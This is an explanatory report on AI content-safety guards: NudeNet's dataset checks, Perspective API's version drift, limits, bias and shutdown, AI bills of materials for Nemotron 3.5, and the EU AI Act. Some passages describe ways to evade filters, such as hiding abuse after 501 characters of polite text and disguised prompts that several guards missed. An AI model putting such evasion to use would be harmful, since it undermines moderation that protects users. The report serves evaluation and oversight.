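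The Centre recommends that people who distribute or use datasets take appropriate steps to make sure the datasets contain no abuse material, if necessary with help from organisations that can verify images. It also wants distributors to give users a way to report illegal content, ethics boards to ask about data sources, and governments to regulate how developers build AI.

The first recommendation is hard for a researcher to follow alone. Viewing suspect pictures is harmful and legally risky, and a researcher who has downloaded them already possesses them. Maiberg calls such possession "technically criminal" even for people who didn't know they had the images. US federal law, however, punishes only knowing possession. That gives people a reason not to look, since anyone who finds such images then knowingly possesses them and has to delete and report them promptly.

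Hash matching doesn't require anyone to view the images, and established research groups can do it. For *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), a study of how to detect image generators adapted to produce abuse images, researchers had to collect adult sexual content from the internet. They ran it through Safer, a detection tool from the child-safety non-profit Thorn, and removed whatever it flagged. Russo has complained that independent developers can't get such tools. Relying on a cloud service's scanner is also risky, as his own experience shows, because the person who uploaded the files may be reported.

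Matching against known images can't guarantee a clean dataset either, because it misses any image that no child-protection organisation has on file. Even the Centre did not look for new material in NudeNet, so it would be unreasonable to blame a researcher for missing such an image. It is much harder to excuse failing to arrange any check on 700,000 pictures scraped partly from pornography sites.

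That check is best done before publication. A collector could compute the hashes and send only those to a child-protection organisation, and a host could refuse to list a large set of scraped images without proof of the check. One check in 2019 could have spared every later user from arranging their own, though it would have caught only images already known at the time. A reporting channel would take even less work. Academic Torrents' information page has a form for copyright complaints and a general email address, but no separate route for reporting abuse images.

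Even with better checks, developers of nudity guards would still depend on pictures taken without permission. Cintaqia and colleagues propose a data trust, which would hold nude and sexual images from people who had agreed to their use in research. Those people would also have a say in how the trust was run. Its collection would probably be much smaller than NudeNet's, and the volunteers might not resemble the people whose pictures a guard has to classify. But the trust would know who had received the images, and could contact those recipients if a volunteer withdrew consent.

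## Perspective API: a shared toxicity filter that changed and then closed

Nobody could recall NudeNet because its users had their own copies. Perspective API, a free service that scores how abusive a comment is, runs on the computers of Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and its users never had a copy of the model. Jigsaw has changed the model without notice and will switch the service off on 31 December 2026.

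### How the service worked

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. A website's software sends it a piece of text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes, such as insult, threat and profanity. The main attribute is toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service covers 18 languages.

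*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw built Perspective API. Crowd workers rated comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw merged each comment's ratings into one label and trained a neural network to predict the label for new text. It built a separate set of models from 16 million comments that the New York Times had already moderated.

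Each website decides what to do with a score. Jigsaw advised against fully automatic moderation, but an older plugin for news sites, The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, rejects comments that score above 0.8 by default. OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), a tool for cleaning training data, has a default cut-off of 0.5. A comment that scored 0.6 could therefore be published on a news site but removed from a training dataset.

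### From comment sections to language models

By 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw’s AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. Language model developers had also started to use it. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, says in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to test their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. The usual test was RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings. A model completes them, and Perspective scores the completions.

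Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| Testing language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training text | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

In 140 of these papers, researchers used Perspective as an instrument, so its mistakes affected their results. The boundaries between the uses are somewhat unclear. One person sorted the papers, and a language model given the same excerpts chose the same category only 80% of the time. The survey also omits any work companies didn't publish.

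### Updates without version numbers

A toxicity filter needs retraining because slurs and slang change, and its users need to know when it has been retrained. In 2018 Jigsaw gave its models version numbers, such as TOXICITY@6 that August, but when Hartmann and colleagues used the service in 2026, it had no public version identifier. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all.

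In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset published with scores in 2020. By February 2023, when they rescored it, about 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. They report a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

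Many of the changes were corrections. The old version scored a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang at 0.87, and the new one scored it at 0.01. The score for a question about developing an "IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The new version also caught obscene compound words that the old one missed. A moderator would have welcomed the update, but a researcher who compared new scores with old ones could draw a false conclusion.

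That happened to HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds language models as they appear. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers of all 37 models when HELM was only about six months old. Thirteen models' scores changed on the main toxicity measure, which produced 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place even though its output was the same.

Changes to Perspective also affected new research. One published method for making models less toxic had an average worst-case toxicity of 33.2%. A few months later, the same model-generated text scored 23.6%. Someone who resubmitted an identical method and compared its new score with the published one would have appeared to improve on it by almost ten percentage points.

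Version pinning, in which a supplier gives each version a permanent name and lets users keep requesting old ones, would have prevented this. It costs money, because the old models have to stay online, and it preserves known errors such as the one about the football club. Printing a version label on every response would have cost almost nothing and shown researchers when to rescore. Without a label, a company could not have recorded the filter's version in a list of components.

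Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed set of sentences and rescore it each time they add a model. Rescoring a few hundred sentences would have been free and enough to reveal a large update. HELM's maintainers could have found the problem this way, although only Jigsaw could have prevented it.

### Limits the documentation left out

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 or 90 words, according to earlier research that Hartmann and colleagues cite. The published documentation did not mention this limit. A commenter could therefore have kept abuse from being scored by putting a long enough polite paragraph in front of it. The limit matters more for training data, because a developer who submitted a 5,000-character web page in one piece would have checked only the first tenth. Any user could have found the limit by adding an insult to the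 end of a long harmless text, but few would have run that test without a reason to suspect a limit.

The annotators are a harder problem. Hartmann and colleagues overstate slightly when they complain that Jigsaw did not document who labelled the data or where the text came from. Jigsaw published its labelling instructions, and VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic* reports that it released individual judgements by almost 9,000 raters. But those belong to public datasets, and the data behind the live service remained partly secret.

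Outsiders could therefore measure the service's biases but not explain them. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found in *Toxic Bias* that a moderator using Perspective would act against four times as many tweets in German as in English translations of the same tweets. The cause might be the German raters, their instructions or the comments they saw. Only Jigsaw could check, and a German newspaper using Perspective could do little except raise its threshold.

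The meaning of a score is also unclear. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 means 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scale of the scores using a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, but few real comment sections have that mix.

Suppose that in such a half-and-half mix, 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 are toxic. A toxic comment is then four times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. On a site where one comment in ten is toxic, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones nine to one, so nine harmless comments would get that score for every four toxic ones, and only 31% of the comments scoring 0.8 would be toxic. A site that chose its threshold by testing its own comments could ignore this, but a social scientist who took the usual advice and counted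 everything above 0.7 as toxic could badly overestimate the amount of abuse.

### What Jigsaw did well

These faults are well known partly because Jigsaw was unusually open. It published model cards, though in 2021 Rieder and Skop found a public one only for the English toxicity model. It also published guidance on thresholds, and Jigsaw's *Research* lists public datasets, open-source tools and many papers on the service's weaknesses. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that its closed competitors may be no better, since nobody can inspect them.

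Within months of the launch, Fortune (2017) reported that the sentence "I am a gay black woman" had a toxicity score of 87%. Jigsaw's own slide presentation also showed bias, with a simply trained model giving 0.82 to an announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival. Jigsaw traced the problem to its training data, in which frequently attacked groups appeared mostly in toxic comments. It added harmless text from Wikipedia to balance the data, but the bias remained. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports a score of 32% for a polite sentence beginning "As a Black woman" and 3% for the same sentence beginning "As a French man".

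### When a filter grades its own effects

Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from a model's training data and then used it to grade the finished model. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this hides the filter's mistakes. An example with invented figures shows how.

Suppose a filter removes 90% of open insults from training text but only 20% of veiled hate, which relies on hints. A model trained on the unfiltered text gives 100 answers of each kind per 1,000. If its answers change in proportion to the training text, a model trained on the filtered text gives 10 answers with open insults and 80 with veiled hate per 1,000.

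| Answers per 1,000 | Unfiltered training | Filtered training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Veiled hate | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| All toxic answers | 200 | 90 | 55% |
| Toxic answers the same filter flags | 110 | 25 | 77% |
| Toxic answers a different guard flags, if it catches 70% of each kind | 140 | 63 | 55% |

Filtering made the model less toxic, but by less than the filter's own figures indicate, because most of the toxic text the model still produces is the kind the filter misses. The other guard also misses a good deal, but it measures the reduction correctly because its misses are unrelated to what the filter removed.

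False alarms also inflate the grade. If the filter wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people as toxic, the developer removes them from the training data, and the model learns to write fewer of them. The filter then flags less of the model's output, which looks like another improvement.

Hartmann and colleagues document the circular use but have not measured how much it inflated any model's published score. NVIDIA ran a similar risk when it used Aegis 2.0 both to train the filter for Nemotron Nano 9B v2 and to evaluate the result, although it also used other tests. The simplest safeguard is to have people read some of the answers the filter passed. In the example, 65 of the 975 unflagged answers are toxic, so a reader who checked 200 of them would find about 13 toxic answers.

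### The closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons for closing Perspective: advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate toxicity tool, and Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026, so users have had at least ten months' notice. Jigsaw offers them no direct help with migration and refers them to unnamed tools that Perspective inspired.

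The closure makes the version problem permanent for researchers. Pozzobon and colleagues proposed solving it by rescoring old text whenever it is compared with new text, but nobody will be able to do that after December. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues submitted 77 public datasets to Perspective and released the resulting 5.9 million scores. To protect privacy and respect licences, they published identifiers instead of the texts, so researchers have to fetch each text from its original source, where some may have disappeared. Researchers can use the archive to check old results, but they can't use it to score text from new models.

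Websites face a more immediate risk. By default, the Coral Project's old plugin skips the toxicity check if it doesn't receive a score within 300 milliseconds. If it does the same when the service is closed, a site still using the plugin in January could publish comments unchecked, and its editors might not notice. Editors can test this now by blocking the connection to Perspective and posting a comment.

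### What users are moving to

The New York Times and Reddit, which Vasserman named as users, don't appear to have announced a replacement. Discourse, which makes forum software, points its users to its own AI plugin, which uses a general-purpose language model to check posts against each community's rules. One forum owner replied that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough for his community, and another participant told him that model was several versions out of date. The documentation for garak, a tool for testing language models, still lists detectors that call Perspective.

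Moving to a language model will probably improve accuracy. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fans of romance games, compared several detectors on posts from Weibo and Reddit. A detector that used DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 score of 0.82 on Weibo and 0.64 on Reddit, compared with 0.45 and 0.30 for Perspective and 0.18 and 0.09 for OpenAI's free moderation service. The posts came from one kind of community, so a newspaper should run its own comparison.

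A more accurate filter can still depend on other parties. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI's moderation service is also free, and that customers reach it through a name ending in "latest", which lets OpenAI change the model under the same name. Detoxify, a popular open-source alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

They also criticize downloadable guards such as Llama Guard, because the written policy that defines harm can change without anyone recording it. That seems to be a problem with users' record-keeping more than with the guards. A company that keeps the model file, the policy and the software settings can reproduce its results indefinitely, which no user of Perspective could do.

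### What a free supplier owes

Jigsaw can fairly answer that it gave away an expensive service for almost ten years and never promised to run it forever. Companies would release fewer free tools if they had to maintain every one permanently. Researchers also chose to build benchmarks on a model they didn't control. Rieder and Skop had asked in 2021 what would happen if Google stopped the project.

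But Jigsaw encouraged researchers to use Perspective and approved them one by one, so unlike NudeNet's author, it could work out whom to warn. It also benefited, because it stored the comments users submitted unless they opted out. A supplier in that position owes its users at least what is easy to provide: a version label, a notice of each update, an accurate account of the tool's limits, and enough time to leave. Jigsaw reliably provided only enough time to leave.

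Hartmann and colleagues also want Jigsaw to release the models for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining score distributions, and suggest that this would cost very little. That must be true of the guidelines. Releasing the models is more difficult, because Jigsaw trained some of them on comments that belong to newspapers, and trolls could use a downloaded copy to practise evading similar filters. Jigsaw could instead give the models to an independent body that would rescore text for researchers on request. Meta made a similar transfer in 2022, when it handed its testing platform Dynabench to MLCommons, a non-profit.

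### Requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a replacement that researchers would run themselves.

| Requirement | What the successor's maintainers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every version a permanent, citable name |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Context | Let it take account of who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
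| Uncertainty | Make scores reflect how far people agree |
| Languages | Test and report each language separately |
| Independence | Keep it open source, free of any one company and separate from what it grades |
| Transparency | Open the model, data and labelling instructions to auditors |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with the communities affected |
| Accountability | Accept outside audits and publish the corrections |
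| Sustainability | Raise money from several institutions, so that one can leave |

Most of these respond to a documented failure, and the one on uncertainty has more support than it may seem to. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, people disagreed to some extent about 85% of the comments, and a single toxicity score doesn't show that disagreement.

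Some of the requirements conflict, however. Hartmann and colleagues admit that a tool that takes account of context needs personal information about speakers and their targets. Openness also makes circular grading easier, which they don't discuss. They don't want the same tool to label training data and grade the resulting models, but anyone could download an open tool and filter training text with it, and its maintainers couldn't stop them. Benchmark organisers would have to keep a second grader private, or ask developers which filters they had used and choose a different one.

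Nobody has built or tested a tool that meets all ten requirements, and Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what one would cost. Insisting on all ten at once could easily stop any from being met. It would be best to start with permanent versions and a plain statement of scope, because they cost little and would have prevented the confusion over HELM. A university group could freeze one copy of an existing downloadable guard with a fixed policy and publish its error rates for each language. That wouldn't settle the arguments about context and legitimacy, but researchers could still check the guard's scores ten years later.

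## The G7 bill of materials for AI, filled in for one guard

A company that wants to know whether it uses NudeNet, or a guard built on Gemma 3, needs a list of what its products contain. Software makers produce such lists for ordinary code, and in May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries proposed a version for AI. Nemotron 3.5 is a fair test of the proposal because NVIDIA has published more about the models and data behind this guard than most developers publish about theirs.

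### What an ordinary SBOM records

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable inventory of a program's components. Those components usually contain smaller ones, so the inventory is nested. The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with 17 partner organisations and published in July 2026. An SBOM that follows it records eight facts about each component: its name, version, producer, licence and identifiers, the components it depends on, a hash of the file, and the method used to compute the hash. Nine further entries describe the SBOM itself, including its author and date.

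Such a list is most useful when somebody announces a flaw. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events, released a fix for a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a server. The flaw had an identifier, CVE-2021-44228, and a known range of affected versions. Many companies had to hunt for Log4j because it had come inside other software. A company with a complete SBOM for each product could have searched its lists and known within minutes which products to update.

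A bill of materials could also have shown which products were unaffected. CISA wants a software bill of materials (SBOM) to include every component, however deeply nested, so that a company can conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect it if the flawed component isn't listed.

A product can contain a flawed component and still be safe, for instance because it never runs the faulty part. Producers can report this in a separate notice, often in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format. A VEX notice gives a product's status for one flaw as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Separate notices make sense because the bill of materials changes only when the product does, while news about flaws can come at any time.

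### The G7 list and its seven clusters

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. The group had outlined the idea a year earlier. Agencies from all seven countries wrote the guidance with the European Commission, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency led the work. It is voluntary and creates no standard or legal requirement, so a company can ignore it or fill in only the easy parts.

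The list has 50 elements in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list's author, version, date, format and signature, and the tool that made it |
| System | 9 | The AI system's name, producer, components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's producer, version, ancestry, limitations, training, licence and hash |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's content, origin, labelling, sensitivity, licence and hash |
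| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security | 4 | Security controls, certifications, security policy and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The model and dataset clusters matter most for tracing a guard's faults. A model's entry can name several producers, such as the company that pre-trained it and the one that fine-tuned it, whereas CISA's general list allows only one producer per component. A dataset's provenance includes how its makers labelled it and how they generated any synthetic data.

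A chatbot company's list could include its guard twice, once as a model and once as a security control, because the G7's examples of security controls include input and output filters. No element is specifically for the rate at which a filter misses harmful content. A company could report that rate under known limitations or security metrics, but a list without it would still look complete.

That would be a serious omission for Nemotron 3.5. NVIDIA reports an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.71 on MM-SafetyBench, a test that combines text with images. These figures are consistent with a test in which every item is harmful. False alarms would then be impossible, so accuracy would equal the share of harmful items caught, and F1 would be 2 × 0.55 / (1 + 0.55) = 0.71. The guard therefore seems to have missed about 45% of the items, although it may define harm differently from the test. A buyer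 would probably want to know this miss rate before most of the 50 elements.

The G7 list supplements CISA's general list, which applies to AI software but adds no AI-specific elements and refers readers to the G7 guidance for those. For Nemotron 3.5, a general SBOM would cover the software that runs the guard, such as PyTorch 2.8.0 and the Transformers library. It might not cover the guard itself, because CISA allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code, which arguably include model weights.

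### The entries for Nemotron 3.5

The two tables below use the guard's model card and a few details from NVIDIA's papers. "Unknown" means the information isn't on the card, though NVIDIA may have published it elsewhere.

| Model element | Public information | Status | Who could complete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Known | |
| Identifier | Its repository name on Hugging Face | Known | |
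| Version | 1.2 | Known | |
| Timestamp | 2 June 2026 | Known | |
| Producer | NVIDIA, with Google for the base model | Known | |
| Description | Purpose and ancestry, but no list of limitations | Partly known | NVIDIA |
| Hash value | None | Unknown | NVIDIA, or anyone who has the file |
| Hash algorithm | None | Unknown | Whoever computes the hash |
| Properties | Transformer with 4 billion parameters and a SigLIP image encoder | Known | |
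| Inputs and outputs | Takes text and one image; gives safety labels, categories and optional reasoning | Known | |
| Training | NVIDIA's LoRA settings, but not Google's earlier training | Partly known | Google |
| Licence | OpenMDW 1.1, plus Google's terms for Gemma | Known | |
| External references | Subcards on bias, explainability, safety and privacy | Known | |

| Dataset element | Public information | Status | Who could complete it |
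|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Three named NVIDIA datasets; the internal and synthetic data have no names | Partly known | NVIDIA |
| Description | Fine-tuning, with about 6,000 samples for testing | Known | |
| Content | Text and images, with only upper limits on the amounts | Partly known | NVIDIA |
| Identifier | The three names, without exact revisions | Partly known | NVIDIA |
| Hash | None | Unknown | NVIDIA |
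| Provenance | Generators, judges, translation service and annotation platform, but not the annotators' employer or each source's share | Partly known | NVIDIA |
| Statistical properties | None | Unknown | NVIDIA |
| Sensitivity | Some very graphic images; nothing on personal data | Partly known | NVIDIA |
| Dependencies | Aegis 2.0, SuperAnnotate, Google Translate and some loosely named models | Partly known | NVIDIA |
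| Licence | None | Unknown | NVIDIA, and Wikimedia for its images |

Nine of the 13 model elements are known, but only one of the ten dataset elements is. Another reader might grade a few elements differently, but the imbalance would remain. An investigator looking for a labelling error needs the dataset elements most.

NVIDIA could fill nearly every gap. A company deploying the guard could compute the model's hash itself but would have to ask for the rest. It could also hash the current public copy of a dataset, but it couldn't tell whether NVIDIA had trained on that copy or an earlier one.

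Strictly, each dataset should have its own ten entries. Most of them could be filled in for the v3 dataset, because Joshi and colleagues published its size, its languages and most of the steps in making it, but almost none could be for NVIDIA's internal images. The guard supports 12 languages and the v3 dataset covers nine, so in at least three languages it must rely on other data or on what Gemma had already learned. If buyers had the missing counts of samples per language, they would know where to test first.

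Some of the known entries are too vague for a computer to match. NVIDIA lists a "Qwen 235B model", but Alibaba has released several models of that size. If Alibaba announced a fault in one of them, a search wouldn't show whether NVIDIA had used it.

The list also has to be nested to be of much use. NVIDIA's card doesn't mention Anthropic's hh-rlhf, which reached the guard's suppliers through Aegis 2.0. A company searching its lists for hh-rlhf would find Nemotron 3.5 only if the v3 dataset's entry linked to an entry for Aegis 2.0 that listed hh-rlhf as a source.

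CISA asks whoever writes a bill of materials to say whether a missing fact is unknown or withheld. NVIDIA presumably knows who employed its guard's annotators, so a large customer could press for an answer. But NVIDIA may not know what text Google used to train Gemma, in which case pressing it wouldn't help.

### Formats, hashes and signatures

Most SBOMs use one of two open formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, which both people and software can read. Version 3 of SPDX introduced profiles, sets of fields for particular purposes, including one for AI and one for datasets. The AI profile has fields for a model's limitations, its safety risks, and the decision threshold behind a reported score. The threshold field is especially useful for guards. SPDX can also link a model to the datasets its developer used for training and testing.

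CycloneDX treats models and datasets as additional component types. *Minimum Elements*, a draft mapping for the SBOM-checking tool sbomqs, gives a model the type "machine-learning-model" and a training dataset the type "data", and puts training details in a model-card section. In this format, Nemotron 3.5 and Gemma-3-4B-it would each be a "machine-learning-model" component, and the v3 dataset would be a "data" component.

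Both formats can include cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing a single weight in a model file changes its hash, so a company can check its download by comparing the file's hash with the one on the list. But someone who swapped the file could swap the hash as well, so the G7 list also has an element for a digital signature. The author signs the list with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether it has changed since. A developer can sign the model files in the same way.

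A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that its contents are true or that the guard is good. If NVIDIA's annotators had marked veiled threats as safe, NVIDIA could still have signed the resulting guard, and every customer would have received the faulty file unaltered. A signature on a finished list also doesn't prove which data went into the model.

Some research tools are meant to prove that by recording training as it happens. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several, including AIBoMGen, which produces a signed list during training with hashes and details of the datasets, the model and the computing environment. NVIDIA could use such a tool for its own fine-tuning, but it couldn't record Google's training of Gemma, which has already happened.

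Hashes are also a poor way to trace which models a guard was built from. Log4j often remains a recognisable file inside a larger program, so a scanner can find it. But NVIDIA merged its adapter into Gemma's weights, so the hash of the resulting weights doesn't match Gemma's. Hugging Face also lists two quantised copies of Nemotron 3.5, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, and their hashes would be different too. A company searching its systems for Gemma would find one of these copies only if somebody had recorded where it came from.

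### What automatic tools leave out

Few developers will want to fill in 50 elements by hand, so the quality of automatic tools matters. Erfan and colleagues ran one such tool, from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool reads a model's page, writes a list in CycloneDX format and scores the list's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and the highest was 68.7.

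Even this average overstates how complete the lists are, because every list received 20 points for required fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which the tool can fill in without any information about the model. The other categories earned about 37 of the remaining 80 points before penalties. The fields that would help trace a guard's faults were often empty.

| Field | Share of lists that contain it |
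|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The zero for intended use probably has more to do with the tool than with omissions by developers, since many model cards have a section on it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear, and they tested no other tool. Still, documentation clearly made a difference, as limitations appeared in 49% of the lists for models with both a research paper and a declared dataset, but in only 7% for models with neither.

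A high score also doesn't guarantee useful data. Erfan and colleagues list Google's ShieldGemma among their examples of top-scoring models, even though Google describes the model's training data only vaguely.

The tool might do badly on Nemotron 3.5 as well. NVIDIA describes the guard's datasets, generators and judges in prose. The page's machine-readable metadata appears to link only one dataset, and the family tree shows the two quantised copies but no parent model. A list made from those fields alone would leave out Gemma, the largest component. NVIDIA could fix this in a few minutes by declaring the base model and the other datasets there.

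### How far the comparison with software holds

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that a list does little for security by itself, and that companies need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. A scanner looks up identifiers, and guards differ most from ordinary software in this respect.

A given version of Log4j either had the flaw or didn't, and installing the patch removed it. A guard's blind spot, by contrast, is a matter of degree. If Google found that Gemma 3 misses 40% of threats in Thai but only 10% in English, those figures would depend on Google's test messages and instructions. The weakness might have no identifier, so two companies could describe it differently and never connect their reports. Fixing it would probably mean retraining the model, which could introduce new mistakes.

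Guards built on Gemma 3 might not all share the weakness, so NVIDIA would have to test Nemotron 3.5 to find out. During testing, it could accurately list the guard as "under investigation" in a VEX notice. But if the guard missed 15% of Thai threats, NVIDIA would have to decide whether that counted as "affected", and another developer might use a different threshold. A more useful notice would include the miss rate, the guard's version and settings, and a set of test messages that other developers could run on their own guards.

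Knowing which products share a part would still save a lot of work. Suppose a company runs 40 products, each with a different guard, and its lists show that three of the guards come from Gemma 3. Testing those three on 200 Thai threats each takes 600 checks, while testing all 40 would take 8,000. The company could start the same day, without waiting for each supplier to work out whether its guard had a problem.

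The company can't clear the other 37 products, although it could have with Log4j. The first Llama Guard, WildGuard and Octopus all missed Wu and colleagues' disguised prompts, even though they have different base models. Guards can share a blind spot simply because their developers all neglected the same thing, and a list of components wouldn't reveal that link. So the lists can help the company decide which products to test first, but not which ones it can skip.

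The comparison with software works much better when the problem is a simple fact about a component. A list that named NudeNet's dataset would have let companies find the original classifier in their products six years later. A list would also help companies find a tampered model file or a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use.

Lists are less useful for hosted services such as Perspective API. CISA warns that such services can change so often that issuing a new list for every change could overwhelm the provider and the customer.

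### Criticism of the guidance

The most detailed criticism of the G7 list comes from two supporters of AI SBOMs: Allan Friedman, who led work on SBOMs in the US government, and Nick Leiserson, a former White House official. They want governments to require AI SBOMs eventually, but in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) they object that the list can't serve as a minimum if none of it is mandatory. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. And they regret that the agencies didn't consult broadly on the list, whereas the US government consulted industry, researchers and open-source developers on the first SBOM baseline in 2021.

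As a starting point for such a consultation, they offer 21 fields, nine for models and 12 for datasets. They expect a dataset's origin, ancestry and processing history to be hard to fill in, partly because many of the largest developers treat training data as a trade secret. They would keep those fields anyway and have suppliers record the gaps, hoping that customers will start to ask about them.

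Companies are more likely to complete 21 fields than 50, and a short list would be more useful if companies left the long one blank. But the shorter list's field for processing history covers only cleaning, filtering, augmentation and curation, and doesn't mention labelling, which the G7 list includes. Labels largely determine what a guard treats as harmful, so a list for guards should include who or what assigned them.

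Friedman and Leiserson also propose contract wording that customers could use before anyone agrees on a standard list. The supplier would keep an inventory of its software, models and datasets, detailed enough to assess quickly whether a newly discovered problem affected its product. The supplier wouldn't have to show the customer this inventory, which would make the terms easier to accept, but the customer would have to trust that it existed and was accurate. If not, the customer's main remedy would be a claim for breach of contract.

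### Early adoption and procurement

Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that says it already keeps AI SBOMs internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements. Security companies such as Cisco, Wiz and Palo Alto Networks are moving to help customers track the models and datasets they use, according to TechInformed. Some small open projects build directly on the G7 guidance. An early-stage package on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software, writes lists that follow the G7 clusters, and OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI* turns the elements into a machine-readable vocabulary. Guards are still far from routinely coming with a list.

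Governments could speed this up by refusing to buy AI systems without a bill of materials. TechInformed reports that CISA said in 2025 that no US law or binding government-wide policy required federal agencies to obtain even ordinary SBOMs from software vendors. The White House budget office loosened a related policy in January 2026, when it withdrew its rules on suppliers' security attestations and left agencies to judge the risks themselves, according to *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

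US law requires an SBOM for certain medical devices, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires one for products with digital elements. The US Commerce Department first proposed that makers of connected vehicles file an SBOM each year, but it accepted objections that the information was sensitive. Manufacturers must instead certify that they have checked their supply chains, and they must keep the evidence, which may include an SBOM, in case the department asks for it.

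A US contract clause on AI takes a similar approach. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers many purchases of language-model products that handle government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that contractors must pass many of the clause's duties on to subcontractors that develop, deploy or run the AI, and must document how they chose and oversaw those subcontractors. A guard's supplier could offer an AI SBOM as part of that documentation.

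Morgan Lewis expects the G7 guidance to influence vendor contracts and security questionnaires even where no law requires a list. For riskier uses, the firm suggests that buyers consider requiring an updated list whenever a model or dataset changes. A government department or a large bank could probably get a guard's supplier to agree to this, but a small company that downloads the same guard for free has no negotiated contract in which to require it.

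## The EU AI Act: duties along the chain of suppliers

Without a contract, a company can demand information about a guard only if a law gives it that right, which the EU AI Act of 2024 does in some cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the combined text.

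The Act assigns most duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. A company that combines Google's model with NVIDIA's guard and offers the result as its own chatbot is therefore the provider of that chatbot, although it made neither part.

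Most of the duties concern high-risk systems and have not started to apply.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Documentation by makers of general-purpose models (Article 53) | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material (Article 5) | Since 2 December 2026 |
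| High-risk duties, including Article 25, for listed uses such as recruitment and education | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, including Article 25, for regulated products and their safety components | From 2 August 2028 |

### When a guard is a "safety component"

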